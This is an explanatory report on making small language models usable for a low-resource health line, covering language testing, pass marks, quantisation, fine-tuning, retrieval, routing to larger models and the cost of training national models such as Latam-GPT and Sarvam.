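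Models that accept speech directly don't need a separate transcription step, but they need the same test. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, which adapts Google's Gemma 4 E2B, takes text and speech in 69 African languages. It accepts at most 30 seconds of audio, half as long as the one-minute voice messages in the earlier cost example. Sunbird AI has released it only as a preview and warns against using it in live services because the weights will change.

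People also mix languages. A Zimbabwean might begin a message in Shona, name the medicine in English and finish in either language. Daily News reports that such mixtures often confuse models, and that Econet's new Shona model now handles them. Econet is also training it on six Shona dialects. A test that left out mixed messages, or rewrote them in correct Shona, would lose some of the hardest cases. A better test would grade them as a separate group, and do the same for messages in any dialect common in the district.

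Services that detect the language before picking a model or a set of instructions can also fail at the detection step. GSMA and the French company Pleias built CommonLingua to identify 61 African languages, and they report that it beats rival tools by more than 10 points. It is still right only 83% of the time on their benchmark, and short texts in mixed languages are probably harder. Asking the patient to choose a language once, at the first message, avoids the problem.

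### Setting the pass mark

No single score is good enough for every job. If a right answer does an amount of good *b* and a wrong one an amount of harm *h*, answering is better than staying silent when

share of answers that are right > *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*)

If a correct topic label saves a clerk 10 cents' worth of time and a wrong one costs 20 cents to trace, the pass mark is 67%. The model in the example scores just above that in the local language, but with only 200 questions the margin is too small to rely on. If wrong advice about a child's dose does 50 times as much harm as right advice does good, the pass mark is 98%, and the model fails in both languages. The formula counts only the questions that the model answers, so a model that declines the hard ones can pass where one that answers them fails, provided that it refers those patients to a nurse.

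An average can hide rare but serious errors, so dangerous answers need a separate limit. If graders find none in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 200 answers with no dangerous ones, the rate could therefore still be 1.5%, which at 10,000 questions a day would mean 150 dangerous answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 graded answers with no dangerous ones. If two graders each spent a minute on every answer, that would take 100 hours of work in total.

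Few clinic networks will do that for every topic, so it makes sense to set the limits by topic. After a small test, the model could answer questions about opening hours and vaccination days, while anything about doses, pregnancy or a sick infant would go straight to a nurse. If a provider later replaces the hosted model, or a technician installs a smaller file or changes the instructions, running the same 200 questions again will show whether the service has got worse.

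## Improving a small model without training a new one

The model in the last example answered 68% of the local-language questions correctly, which is too low for most uses. Four changes can raise a small model's score, or fit a better model on the same machine, for far less than the cost of a new model. Quantisation needs only the model file, fine-tuning needs labelled examples, retrieval needs documents, and passing hard questions to a larger model needs a network connection. It makes sense to try them in that order, except that a service built on local facts, like the health line, needs retrieval from the start.

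### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. Eight bits allow 256 values, 4 bits allow 16, 3 bits allow 8 and 2 bits allow only 4. The software usually takes the weights in groups, often of 128, and stores a scale and an offset for each group:

weight ≈ scale × (code − offset)

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7. At 4 bits, the 16 available values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.43 is rounded to 0.4. At 2 bits, the four available values are 0.5 apart, so the same weight is rounded to 0.2. Each layer of the model works on the output of the layer before, so these rounding errors build up.

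Quantizing a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits, costs almost nothing. Developers and volunteers publish ready-made quantized files for most popular models, and converting a small model takes minutes on a laptop. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains that Q4_K_M, a common format for phones and laptops, keeps the most sensitive weights at 6 bits and the rest at 4.

In *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed Alibaba's Qwen3 models step by step. They used AWQ, which runs sample text through the model to choose scales that disturb its output least. The table shows scores for the versions without conversation training on MMLU, a test where guessing scores 25%.

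| Parameters, billions | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 52% | 52% | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| 1.7 | 61% | 61% | 58% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% | 69% | 52% | 25% |
| 8 | 77% | 77% | 74% | 58% | 25% |
| 14 | 81% | 81% | 79% | 71% | 24% |

Quantizing the models to 8 bits caused no measurable loss at any size. At 4 bits, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 5 points and the largest lost 2. At 3 bits, every model under two billion parameters lost at least 20. The quantization method matters as much as model size. With plain rounding, the smallest model lost 16 points at 4 bits instead of 5.

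These results used one scale for a whole row of weights. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, gave each group of 128 weights its own scale and lost less accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 55.9% on their ten English tests before compression, 54.7% at 4 bits with AWQ and 48.8% at 3 bits. AQLM, a slower method that builds weights from a learned table of values, reached 51.2% at about 2 bits. Replacing some of the sample text with questions like those in the tests added 2.3 points to the same model at 2 bits with another method, SignRound, and nothing at 4 bits. An organisation that uses a 4-bit file therefore has little reason to prepare its own sample text, at least in English.

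The loss in performance at 4 bits varies widely from task to task. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 21% at 8 bits to 13% at 4 bits, while the 32-billion-parameter version lost less than half a point. In *How Small is Enough?* (2025), small programming models repaired on average 0.25 fewer bugs at 8 bits than at full precision, and 11.25 fewer at 4 bits. Averages can hide large differences between models. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% at 4 bits on a set of medical exam questions, while BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training, lost 19.7%.

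*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found no clear loss in task completion when a 9-billion-parameter model ran at 4 bits instead of 16. The model completed 80.0% of its tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version was also faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

That last comparison is the useful one for a clinic, which usually has to choose between files of similar size. In Zheng and colleagues' table, the 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 2.5 GB and scores 69%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 3.4 GB and scores 61%. So if memory is the limit, the largest model that fits at 4 bits is usually the best choice. If no larger model fits and there is memory to spare, 8 bits are safer, and *SynConfRoute* (2026), a study of programming models, recommends them for all models under three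 billion parameters. However, the four models in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) ran 46–54% faster at 4 bits than at 8 on ordinary processors.

At 2 bits, the simplest quantisation methods produce obvious nonsense. At 4 bits the text stays fluent, but more of the answers are wrong. Quantisation can also make a model less safe. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised the share of harmful requests that models under two billion parameters complied with by 2.6 percentage points. A cruder test that searched the replies for refusal phrases gave a change of 4.7 points. In the same study, rearranging the order of questions in a batch changed about as many of the 8-bit models' answers as quantisation did. A service choosing between two model files should therefore compare their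 total scores rather than individual answers.

### Fine-tuning with a small added part

Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = W + B × A

Low-rank adaptation leaves a model's existing table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two smaller tables, A and B, whose product is added to it. If W has *k* rows and *d* columns, A has *r* rows and *d* columns and B has *k* rows and *r* columns, where *r* is a small number called the rank. Their product therefore has the same shape as W. A table of 2,048 by 2,048 holds about 4.2 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (2,048 + 2,048), or about 66,000 numbers, which is 1.6% as many. The software can also store W at 4 bits per weight during training, so a small model fits easily on a gaming graphics card.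 Training produces a file of some tens of megabytes that a technician can merge into the model or keep separate.

Cersosimo did this with the multiple-choice test of narrow jobs described earlier, using about 870 of the questions for training and 108 others for testing. The scores rose by these amounts:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Gain on 108 unseen questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 | +6 points |
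| SmolLM2 360M | 0.36 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | +19 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | +26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 3 | +27 |

Fine-tuning improved the smallest models least, although they had the most room to improve, so it doesn't make up for a model being too small for the task. The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. All the questions come from 158 basic patterns, so many test questions closely resemble training questions.

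Computing time is cheap at this scale. In the larger study described next, fine-tuning a model with under one billion parameters took about 16 hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, with up to 200,000 examples shown twice each. At that rate, 1,000 examples of similar length shown three times would take about seven minutes. Even the 16-hour run would cost $38 at the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis gives for a more powerful H100. Writing the examples costs more. If two people each spend a minute on every one of 1,000 examples, they work 33 hours in total, which costs $67 at $2 an hour.

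### Tuned small models against untuned frontier models

The strongest claim for fine-tuning comes from that larger study, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026). Christou and Tsoumakas gave models a sentence with two marked names and asked which relation connected them, such as "educated at" or "founded". The answer had to match a label from a fixed list. They tuned five models of 0.36 to 3 billion parameters on general text, literary text or a mixture, with and without two worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 30 versions.

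They scored the versions on seven general tests and two literary ones using F1, which combines precision (the share of the reported relations that are right) and recall (the share of the real relations that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages for the general tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the instructions and the list of labels, but no tuning or examples.

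| Model | No examples in the prompt | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, tuned | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SmolLM2 360M, tuned | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | – |

In the headline result, the half-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, but the smaller model had two examples to copy from and GPT-5.4 had none. Without examples, the smaller model's lead shrinks from 14 points to 2. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once and treat differences under three points as no more than suggestive. Their like-for-like comparison uses a tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which beat both frontier models on all seven tests when none of the models had examples. That is a clear win, but the win for models under one billion parameters depends on the examples.

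Other parts of the set-up also put the frontier models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without written reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had to reproduce the labels exactly, so a reply that named the right relation in other words counted as wrong. Only the tuned models had been trained on the labels. On the literary tests, 13% of GPT-5.4's replies and 10% of Claude's were not on the list of labels. A program that accepted only listed labels would have removed some of these errors. Both companies have also since released newer models.

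The literary results look even better for small models, with 0.83 for a tuned 3-billion-parameter model against 0.58 for GPT-5.4. But one of the two literary tests took its labels from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the tuned models partly learned to imitate its choices. On the other, which the researchers treat as the cleaner check, the score was 0.92 against 0.83.

Christou and Tsoumakas also trained RoBERTa, an older model that sorts text into categories and cannot write, separately for each test. With 125 million parameters, it averaged 0.83, matching the best model with under one billion. The small models' advantage therefore comes from training on the task and does not require a new design or any special ability. A clinic that only needs to sort messages into ten topics could consider a classifier like this, which is smaller still.

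The comparison is fair for an organisation that could buy either a small model tuned on many labelled examples or a large one given only instructions. It is not evidence that small models understand text better, because nobody tuned the large ones. Few clinics have enough labelled examples for this kind of tuning, and every test was in English.

Tuned models with under one billion parameters often answered "other" when the text only implied a relation, as when "graduating from" a school implied "educated at". Models tuned on several sets of labels sometimes used a label from the wrong set, such as "inception" instead of the listed "founded", or invented labels by joining parts of existing ones. The prompt also has to match the training. SmolLM2 360M scored 0.53 when it was trained and used without examples in the prompt, but 0.24 when it was trained with examples and used without them. Listing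 the allowed labels in the prompt lowered the scores of tuned models by 3 points on average.

The collapse in BioMistral's performance when compressed to 4 bits suggests that specialised training can make a model more sensitive to compression. Christou and Tsoumakas reduced this risk by training the added part on top of weights already stored at 4 bits and testing the models in that form. A clinic that converts a tuned model to a different 4-bit format for its phones still needs to test the converted file.

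Tuning has also worked on text that large models handle badly. In *NaijaHate* (2024), Tonneau and colleagues built a hate-speech detector for Nigerian Twitter from a multilingual model of a few hundred million parameters. They continued the model's training on Nigerian tweets, then tuned it on labelled ones. It beat GPT-3.5, a much larger model they had not tuned. The continued training helped a good deal, but when Christou and Tsoumakas tried the same step with about 80 million tokens of literary text, their score rose by only 0.001, probably because their base model had already been trained on many of the novels. Extra text seems worth collecting when the original developer had little of it, as with Nigerian slang.

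The Nigerian result also shows that a good test score can be misleading. Hateful tweets are rare, and tests with an artificially high share of them overstated real performance at least twofold. Moderators would need to read about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to catch 60% of the hate. The same arithmetic applies to emergencies on a health line. If 1% of 10,000 daily messages are emergencies, and a tuned model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it flags 90 real emergencies and 495 false ones. Nurses would find one emergency in every six or seven flagged messages. That might be acceptable, but measuring this rate requires a test with messages in their natural proportions.

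### Retrieval and tools

Fine-tuning teaches a small model a format or a way of sorting much better than it teaches facts, because the model has little room to store them. The health line's program instead looks up the facts for each question. A technician first splits the ministry's guidelines into passages of a few hundred words. A small program called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the health line's program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. Updating a drug recommendation then means editing a document, with no training.

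Retrieval adds a running cost because the model has to process extra text. If 400 of the health line's 800 input tokens are a guideline passage, retrieval accounts for $12 of the $54 monthly bill on GPT-6 Luna. On a phone, the extra text also adds to the wait for an answer.

Retrieval fails in two places, and the overall score depends on both:

share right = (found × right with the passage) + (not found × right without it)

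If the search finds the correct passage for 85% of questions, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly with it and 10% without it, the service is right 78% of the time. To check whether errors come from the search or the model, graders can give the model the correct passage by hand. If the answers improve sharply, the search is the problem. In a district like the one in the example, a likely cause is language. Keyword search cannot match a question in Shona to a guideline in English, and a small embedding model may have been trained on little Shona, so translating the question or the guidelines may help more than changing the language model.

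A tool is an ordinary program that a language model can call. A model may get the date wrong when it adds six weeks to a baby's birthday, but a few lines of code will calculate it correctly if the model writes the birthday in the right form.

In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) measured how much tools help models of about ten billion parameters or fewer. They ran 27 open models on 50 questions from each of 20 financial data sets, in three setups. In the first setup, the model answered without tools. In the second, a single agent could use a calculator, or search Wikipedia or the web, for up to five rounds. In the third, a supervising agent passed each question to one of three specialist agents.

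| | Bare model | One agent with tools | Supervisor and specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality score (bare model = 0) | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Questions completed | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Average wait | 12 s | 23 s | 23 s |
| Tokens per question | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Energy per question | 4.3 kJ | 8.2 kJ | 7.6 kJ |

The single agent gave the best answers, and adding more agents removed nearly all of the gain. Wang and Brorsson stress that energy per token fell by 71% from the first arrangement to the third. But the agents used so many more tokens that the energy per question, worked out here from their figures, nearly doubled. (They print the energy per token in millijoules. That would mean that their H100 drew a third of a watt, so the unit is almost certainly joules.)

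The main risk for a small service is getting no usable answer. With tools, one question in five ended without one, often because the accumulated searches and results no longer fitted in the model's input. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, could not run the agents at all on most tasks. Wang and Brorsson recommend using the model without tools when an agent fails, which would recover nearly all the missing answers, though at lower quality.

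The benefit also depended on the task. The single agent did best at answering questions and summarising, while bare models were competitive at judging sentiment and picking out names. The detailed rankings are uncertain because each data set had only 50 questions, but the pattern is plausible, since looking things up does not help much with sorting a message. The health line can avoid most of the failures by searching the guidelines for every question instead of letting a small model decide when to search.

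### Passing hard questions to a larger model

A service can also answer most questions with a small model and send only the hard ones to a large model, an arrangement called routing. If the small model tries every question first, then

expected cost = small model's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

At the example prices used earlier, $0.0001 per question for the small model and $0.005 for the large one, passing 20% of questions on to the large model brings the average cost to $0.0001 + 0.2 × $0.005 = $0.0011 per question. This is 78% less than sending every question to the large model, but 11 times the cost of using the small model alone. If the health line used GPT-6 Luna and passed 20% of its questions to GPT-6 Astra, the monthly bill would be $1,134, compared with $5,400 for Astra alone and $54 for Luna alone.

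The saving is worth having only if the program passes on the right questions. Suppose that the small model is right 80% of the time and the large one 95%, and that the program always passes on 20%:

| Small model's errors that get passed on | Right answers overall |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | 99% |
| Half | 89% |
| One in five, the same as picking at random | 83% |
| None | 79% |

The cost is the same in every row. In the last row, the service pays 11 times what the small model alone would cost and gives slightly worse answers. A program that picked at random would have to send 60% of questions to the large model to reach the 89% in the second row, which would cut the saving from 78% to 38%.

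Results on AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, show how badly the choice can go. Suppose the program sends the large model every question that the small model declines to answer. Qwen3.5 4B declined only 11 questions in 100, so routing would save 87% of the large model's cost, but users would receive 73 wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B declined 86 and gave 7 wrong answers, so using it would be much safer but would save only 12%. Those questions were unusually hard, and both models would presumably do better on routine ones.

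A program can look for likely errors in how the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, without waiting for a refusal. A wide spread often goes with a wrong answer. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested how well this signal separates right answers from wrong ones in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, compressed in different ways. Accuracy kept rising with the total number of bits in a model, but the signal was most reliable in medium-sized models at 4 bits. It was no better in the largest models, and it was less reliable in the smallest, which make the most errors. The signal also held up when the researchers added typing errors and slang to the questions. Quantisation to 4 bits therefore need not make routing unreliable.

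Results from 2025 and 2026 are better when software can check the small model's work or divide the task for it. *Minions* (Narayan et al., 2025) paired a local model that read long documents with a frontier model in the cloud that directed it. When the two only exchanged messages, the cloud bill fell 30-fold, but the pair kept only 87% of the frontier model's performance. Having the cloud model split the work into short, simple pieces raised that to 97.9%, and the bill still fell 5.7-fold. The local model had 8 billion parameters, well above the limit for a cheap phone.

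*SynConfRoute* applies routing to programming. A 3-billion-parameter model on the programmer's own computer completes the code, and a program decides, partly by checking the syntax, whether to send the task to a larger model on the organisation's server. On an easy test the small model did as well as models of more than 30 billion parameters, completing 64.7% of the tasks, but on a harder test there was a gap of 9.6%. Someone who had used only the easy test would have concluded that routing was unnecessary. Routing suits code because a computer can detect a missing bracket but not bad advice about a fever. The health line could start with simpler rules, such as passing on any message that mentions pregnancy, a dose or an infant.

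Routing doesn't work without a connection. A phone with no signal has only the small model, so in the example its share of right answers falls from 89% to 80%, and all the lost answers are to questions that the program would have passed on. The app could hold those questions until the signal returns and tell the health worker that they are waiting, which is acceptable for a question about vaccination dates but not for one about a sick child. Passing questions on also sends patients' messages to an outside company, which may defeat the purpose of running a local model.

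A person can also take the place of the larger model. If nurses took the same 20% of the health line's questions at 90 seconds each, they would handle 60,000 a month, which is 1,500 hours of work, or about nine full-time posts. At $2 an hour that would cost $3,000, nearly three times as much as passing the questions to Astra. However, a caller with only a basic phone and a voice signal could still reach the nurses when the internet was down.

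## What it costs to train a new model

The best model that fits the clinic's machines may fail its test even after tuning and with the right guideline passage supplied, and the hosted models may also do badly in the local language. The clinic may then consider training a new model. The computing cost is easy to estimate, and for a small model it is lower than many people expect.

### Six operations per parameter per token

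Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. As in the earlier cost formula, these figures include only the parameters used for each token.

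Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a one-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At that speed, training takes about 4,200 hours on one H100, which costs about $12,600 at $3 an hour.

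Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100 GPUs, that is 4.4 million GPU-hours, which cost about $13 million. The training would take 500 years on one H100, or 90 days on 2,048 of them.

A developer can also train on less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computing. For a model with one billion parameters, that means 20 billion tokens, which would take 84 hours and cost $250. Developers of small models usually train on far more text, because extra training keeps improving a model that will be cheap to run for years.

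Some developers have published enough detail to check the rule:

| Model | Parameters in use, billions | Training tokens, trillions | H100-hours by the rule | Reported by the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 3 | 13,900 | 34,600 hours on A100s, equal to about 10,900 on H100s |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 11 | 78,700 | About $250,000, or 83,000 hours at $3 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 11.2 | 141,000 | 221,000 hours |
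| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 (of 671) | 14.8 | 2.3 million | 2.7 million hours on H800s |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama at a university in Singapore. Each A100 processed 24,000 tokens a second, about half the chip's top speed and better than the rule assumes, so 16 of them could finish in about 90 days. The SmolLM2 figure comes from its developers at Hugging Face (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025). It looks like an estimate made by the same kind of arithmetic, so the close match is weak evidence for the rule. The company's later SmolLM3 ran on 384 H100s for 24 days, over 50% longer than the rule predicts. A planner should probably add 50% to the rule's answer. The H800 in the last row is a version of the H100 with slower links, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

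### What the sum leaves out

The rule covers one run that works the first time. Denain and Wu estimate that total research computing at two Chinese developers cost four to eight times as much as the final runs. A university laboratory that copies a published recipe can skip many of the experiments but will still have crashes, restarts and a few failed runs. Five engineers paid $30,000 each cost $150,000 a year, twelve times as much as the computing for the one-billion-parameter model.

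For most of the languages discussed here, text is scarcer than computing. The collections used for *AfriqueLLM* hold about 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili. One pass over those tokens with a one-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on an H100 and costs $37. The 125-million-parameter MzansiLM would need about two hours to pass over its 3.8 billion tokens once.

Collecting more text costs far more than the computing needed to train on it. If typists paid $2 an hour copied printed books at 1,000 words an hour, and each word made two tokens, a billion new tokens would take 500,000 hours and cost $1 million. Training the one-billion-parameter model on them once would cost about $13. Typing is the most expensive way to collect text. Scanning books or transcribing radio archives would cost much less, but still far more than $13.

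### Brazil and Mexico

In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) ask whether a middle-income country could train its own large model. The model need not be at the frontier, but it should be good enough for schools, courts and public offices, and the government should be able to audit and adapt it. They base its size on DeepSeek-V3 and assume that training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

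They compare two chips, the H100 and the older A100, and two schedules, 90 and 150 days. The number of chips follows from

GPUs = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × top speed × 0.552)

where 0.552 is the share of the top speed that they expect in practice. They price an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, add 30% for the rest of the servers, and add electricity at $110 per megawatt-hour in Brazil and $88 in Mexico. The table gives their cost totals for Brazil, with the other rows worked out from their formulas.

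| | H100, 90 days | H100, 150 days | A100, 90 days | A100, 150 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs | 349 | 210 | 2,240 | 1,344 |
| Electricity, MWh | 890 | 890 | 3,270 | 3,270 |
| Peak power, MW | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Total cost, $ million | 13.9 | 8.4 | 32.6 | 19.7 |

Malagon and colleagues then check each case against limits of 50,000 GPUs for export controls, 10 megawatts for the local grid, and $52 million for the budget. The budget limit is the first-year investment in a Mexican programme to extend internet access. All four cases stay within these limits, and electricity costs at most $360,000 in any of them.

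The study calls training time a policy lever. A government that cannot get enough chips can use fewer for longer, and extending training from 90 to 150 days cuts the number needed by 40%. The longer schedule helps most with old chips, because it brings the A100 cluster's power demand below one megawatt, above which new permits and grid works become likely. But the same training job costs more than twice as much on A100s as on H100s, so in this study old chips are a fallback for a country that cannot buy new ones.

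Some of the numbers need correcting. The text lists about 350 H100s for the 150-day schedule, but the formula gives that number for 90 days. Brazil charges a 16% import duty on GPUs and Mexico charges none, yet the cost table shows nearly the same hardware cost for both countries.

The assumed speed matters more. The study puts an H100's speed at 2,000 trillion operations a second, its maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, and assumes that training reaches 55% of that, or about 1,100 trillion. DeepSeek did use 8-bit arithmetic for much of its run, but the 2.7 million hours it reported work out to only about 340 trillion useful operations a second per chip. At that speed, the job needs about 1,130 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $48 million in Mexico and $56 million in Brazil with the duty. The Brazilian figure is over the study's own limit. A 150-day run would need about 680 chips and cost $29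 million in Mexico or $34 million in Brazil, so Brazil could afford the project only on the longer schedule.

The case against old chips also weakens. The study rates the A100 by its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip has no faster mode. If both chips reached the same share of their 16-bit speed as DeepSeek's chips did, the A100s would cost only about 15% more to buy than the newer chips, though they would still use more electricity.

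Malagon and colleagues count only hardware and electricity, leaving out experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the building. They assume the machines run for months without a break. They also charge the whole purchase to one model, though the country would still own the chips afterwards. Renting the same 2.4 million hours at $3 an hour would cost about $7 million, so buying makes sense only for a country with several years of other work for the machines.

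The study offers little explanation of why a country would want this particular model when DeepSeek has already published the weights of the original. A national copy would cost tens of millions of dollars and give the government control over the training text and a team that knows how to train models, but it would be no more capable than what the country can already download.

### Continuing from an open model, or starting from nothing

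Latam-GPT continued the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text from Latin America. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the sources. India's Sarvam AI started from random parameters instead. By the rule of six, with 40% efficiency and $3 an hour, the final runs compare like this:

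| | Latam-GPT 70B | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Llama 3.1 70B | Random | Random |
| Parameters in use per token, billions | 70 | 2.4 | about 10 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 16 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Operations | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Computing cost | $265,000 | $485,000 | $1.5 million |

Training Sarvam's smaller model from scratch cost less than twice as much as Latam-GPT's extra training, because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Models of this kind often run at less than 40% efficiency, so the true gap is probably wider.

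Slides by Omar Florez, who leads Latam-GPT's pretraining team, use the same rule. NTT DATA's *Latam GPT* (2026) puts the extra training at $360,000, against $1.2 million to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens. The cost is plausible, but for 128 H200 chips to finish the extra training in six days, as the slides claim, each chip would have to run at about twice its top 16-bit speed. At 40% of top speed, the training would take about a month.

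Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports that the project's entire budget was about $550,000, with about $300,000 from Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and $250,000 from CAF, a regional development bank. Split among the project's nearly 200 specialists, that would be about $2,750 each, so their employers must have paid most of the cost.

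The weights came out on 1 June 2026 without any test scores. Araujo (2026), in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, tested the model in Spanish against Meta's own conversational version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller models:

| Percentage right | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHOCLO (facts about Latin America) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
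| Trueque (regional questions checked by people) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

Latam-GPT gained about two points on regional facts and lost 16 on general exam questions. The gain, on the 500-question Trueque test, could be due to chance, and a model less than half the size scored 13 points higher than Latam-GPT on the same test. The most likely cause of the losses is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as its parameters adjust to new text. Florez's slides show the same forgetting during development, when the MMLU score fell from 73% to 63%, and describe mixing science and mathematics text back in to limit it. Araujo cannot rule out the later conversation training as the cause, because the project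 has not released the intermediate version. In a companion post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that the regional text and tests will be useful for longer than the model, since anyone can use them with a newer model through retrieval or tuning.

Other teams choose their text more carefully. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), on models for Southeast Asian languages, describes relying more on worked reasoning, code and translated sentence pairs than on ordinary web pages, so that the model keeps its general skills. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) compares two ways of continuing to train Llama 2 7B in Portuguese. Training on ten billion tokens of educational and scientific text gave better results than training on the full 100 billion, with a fifth of the computing. By the rule of six, the larger run costs about $9,000 and the smaller one under $2,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The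 team behind Portugal's AMALIA reran only the last phase of training of an existing European model with nine billion parameters, according to the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026). That phase used about 100 billion tokens, or about $11,500 of computing.

Sarvam got much more help. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau puts its support, in money and computing, at 2.47 billion rupees, about $27 million at ₹90 to the dollar. For 4,000 H100s over six months, that is ₹141 per GPU-hour, almost exactly what H100s cost in the government's tenders, so nearly all of the support was probably computing. The two final runs in the table would have used about 4% of those hours. Even if they ran at a third of the assumed efficiency, almost nine-tenths of the hours went to other work, such as experiments, later stages of training and other models. Sarvam then raised far more from private investors,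 $346 million in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026).

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports scores close to those of good open models of similar size, such as 82% on MMLU-Pro for the larger model against 81% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Independent results are worse. On a combined index in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), the larger model scores 18 against 33 for gpt-oss-120B, and the smaller one scores 12 against 22 for Alibaba's older Qwen3 30B. On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, Sarvam 30B gave 72 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions, which would rule it out for the health line unless retrieval supplied the facts.

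Sarvam's strongest claim is that its models won about 90% of head-to-head comparisons in 22 Indian languages, in both local and Latin script. Sarvam designed that test itself, built it from 110 English prompts and used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The tokeniser is a more certain gain, because anyone can check it. It splits text in Indian languages into fewer pieces than other open models' tokenisers do, which makes every answer cheaper.

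### What public schemes charge, and who gets in

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year government programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or $1.15 billion. Companies bid to supply most of its GPUs, which it does not own, and the state pays part of each user's bill. The average winning bid was ₹115.85 an hour, 42% below market prices, according to a Rajya Sabha answer (2025) from the upper house of India's parliament. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the price of H100s at about ₹140, or $1.56, an hour by October 2026.

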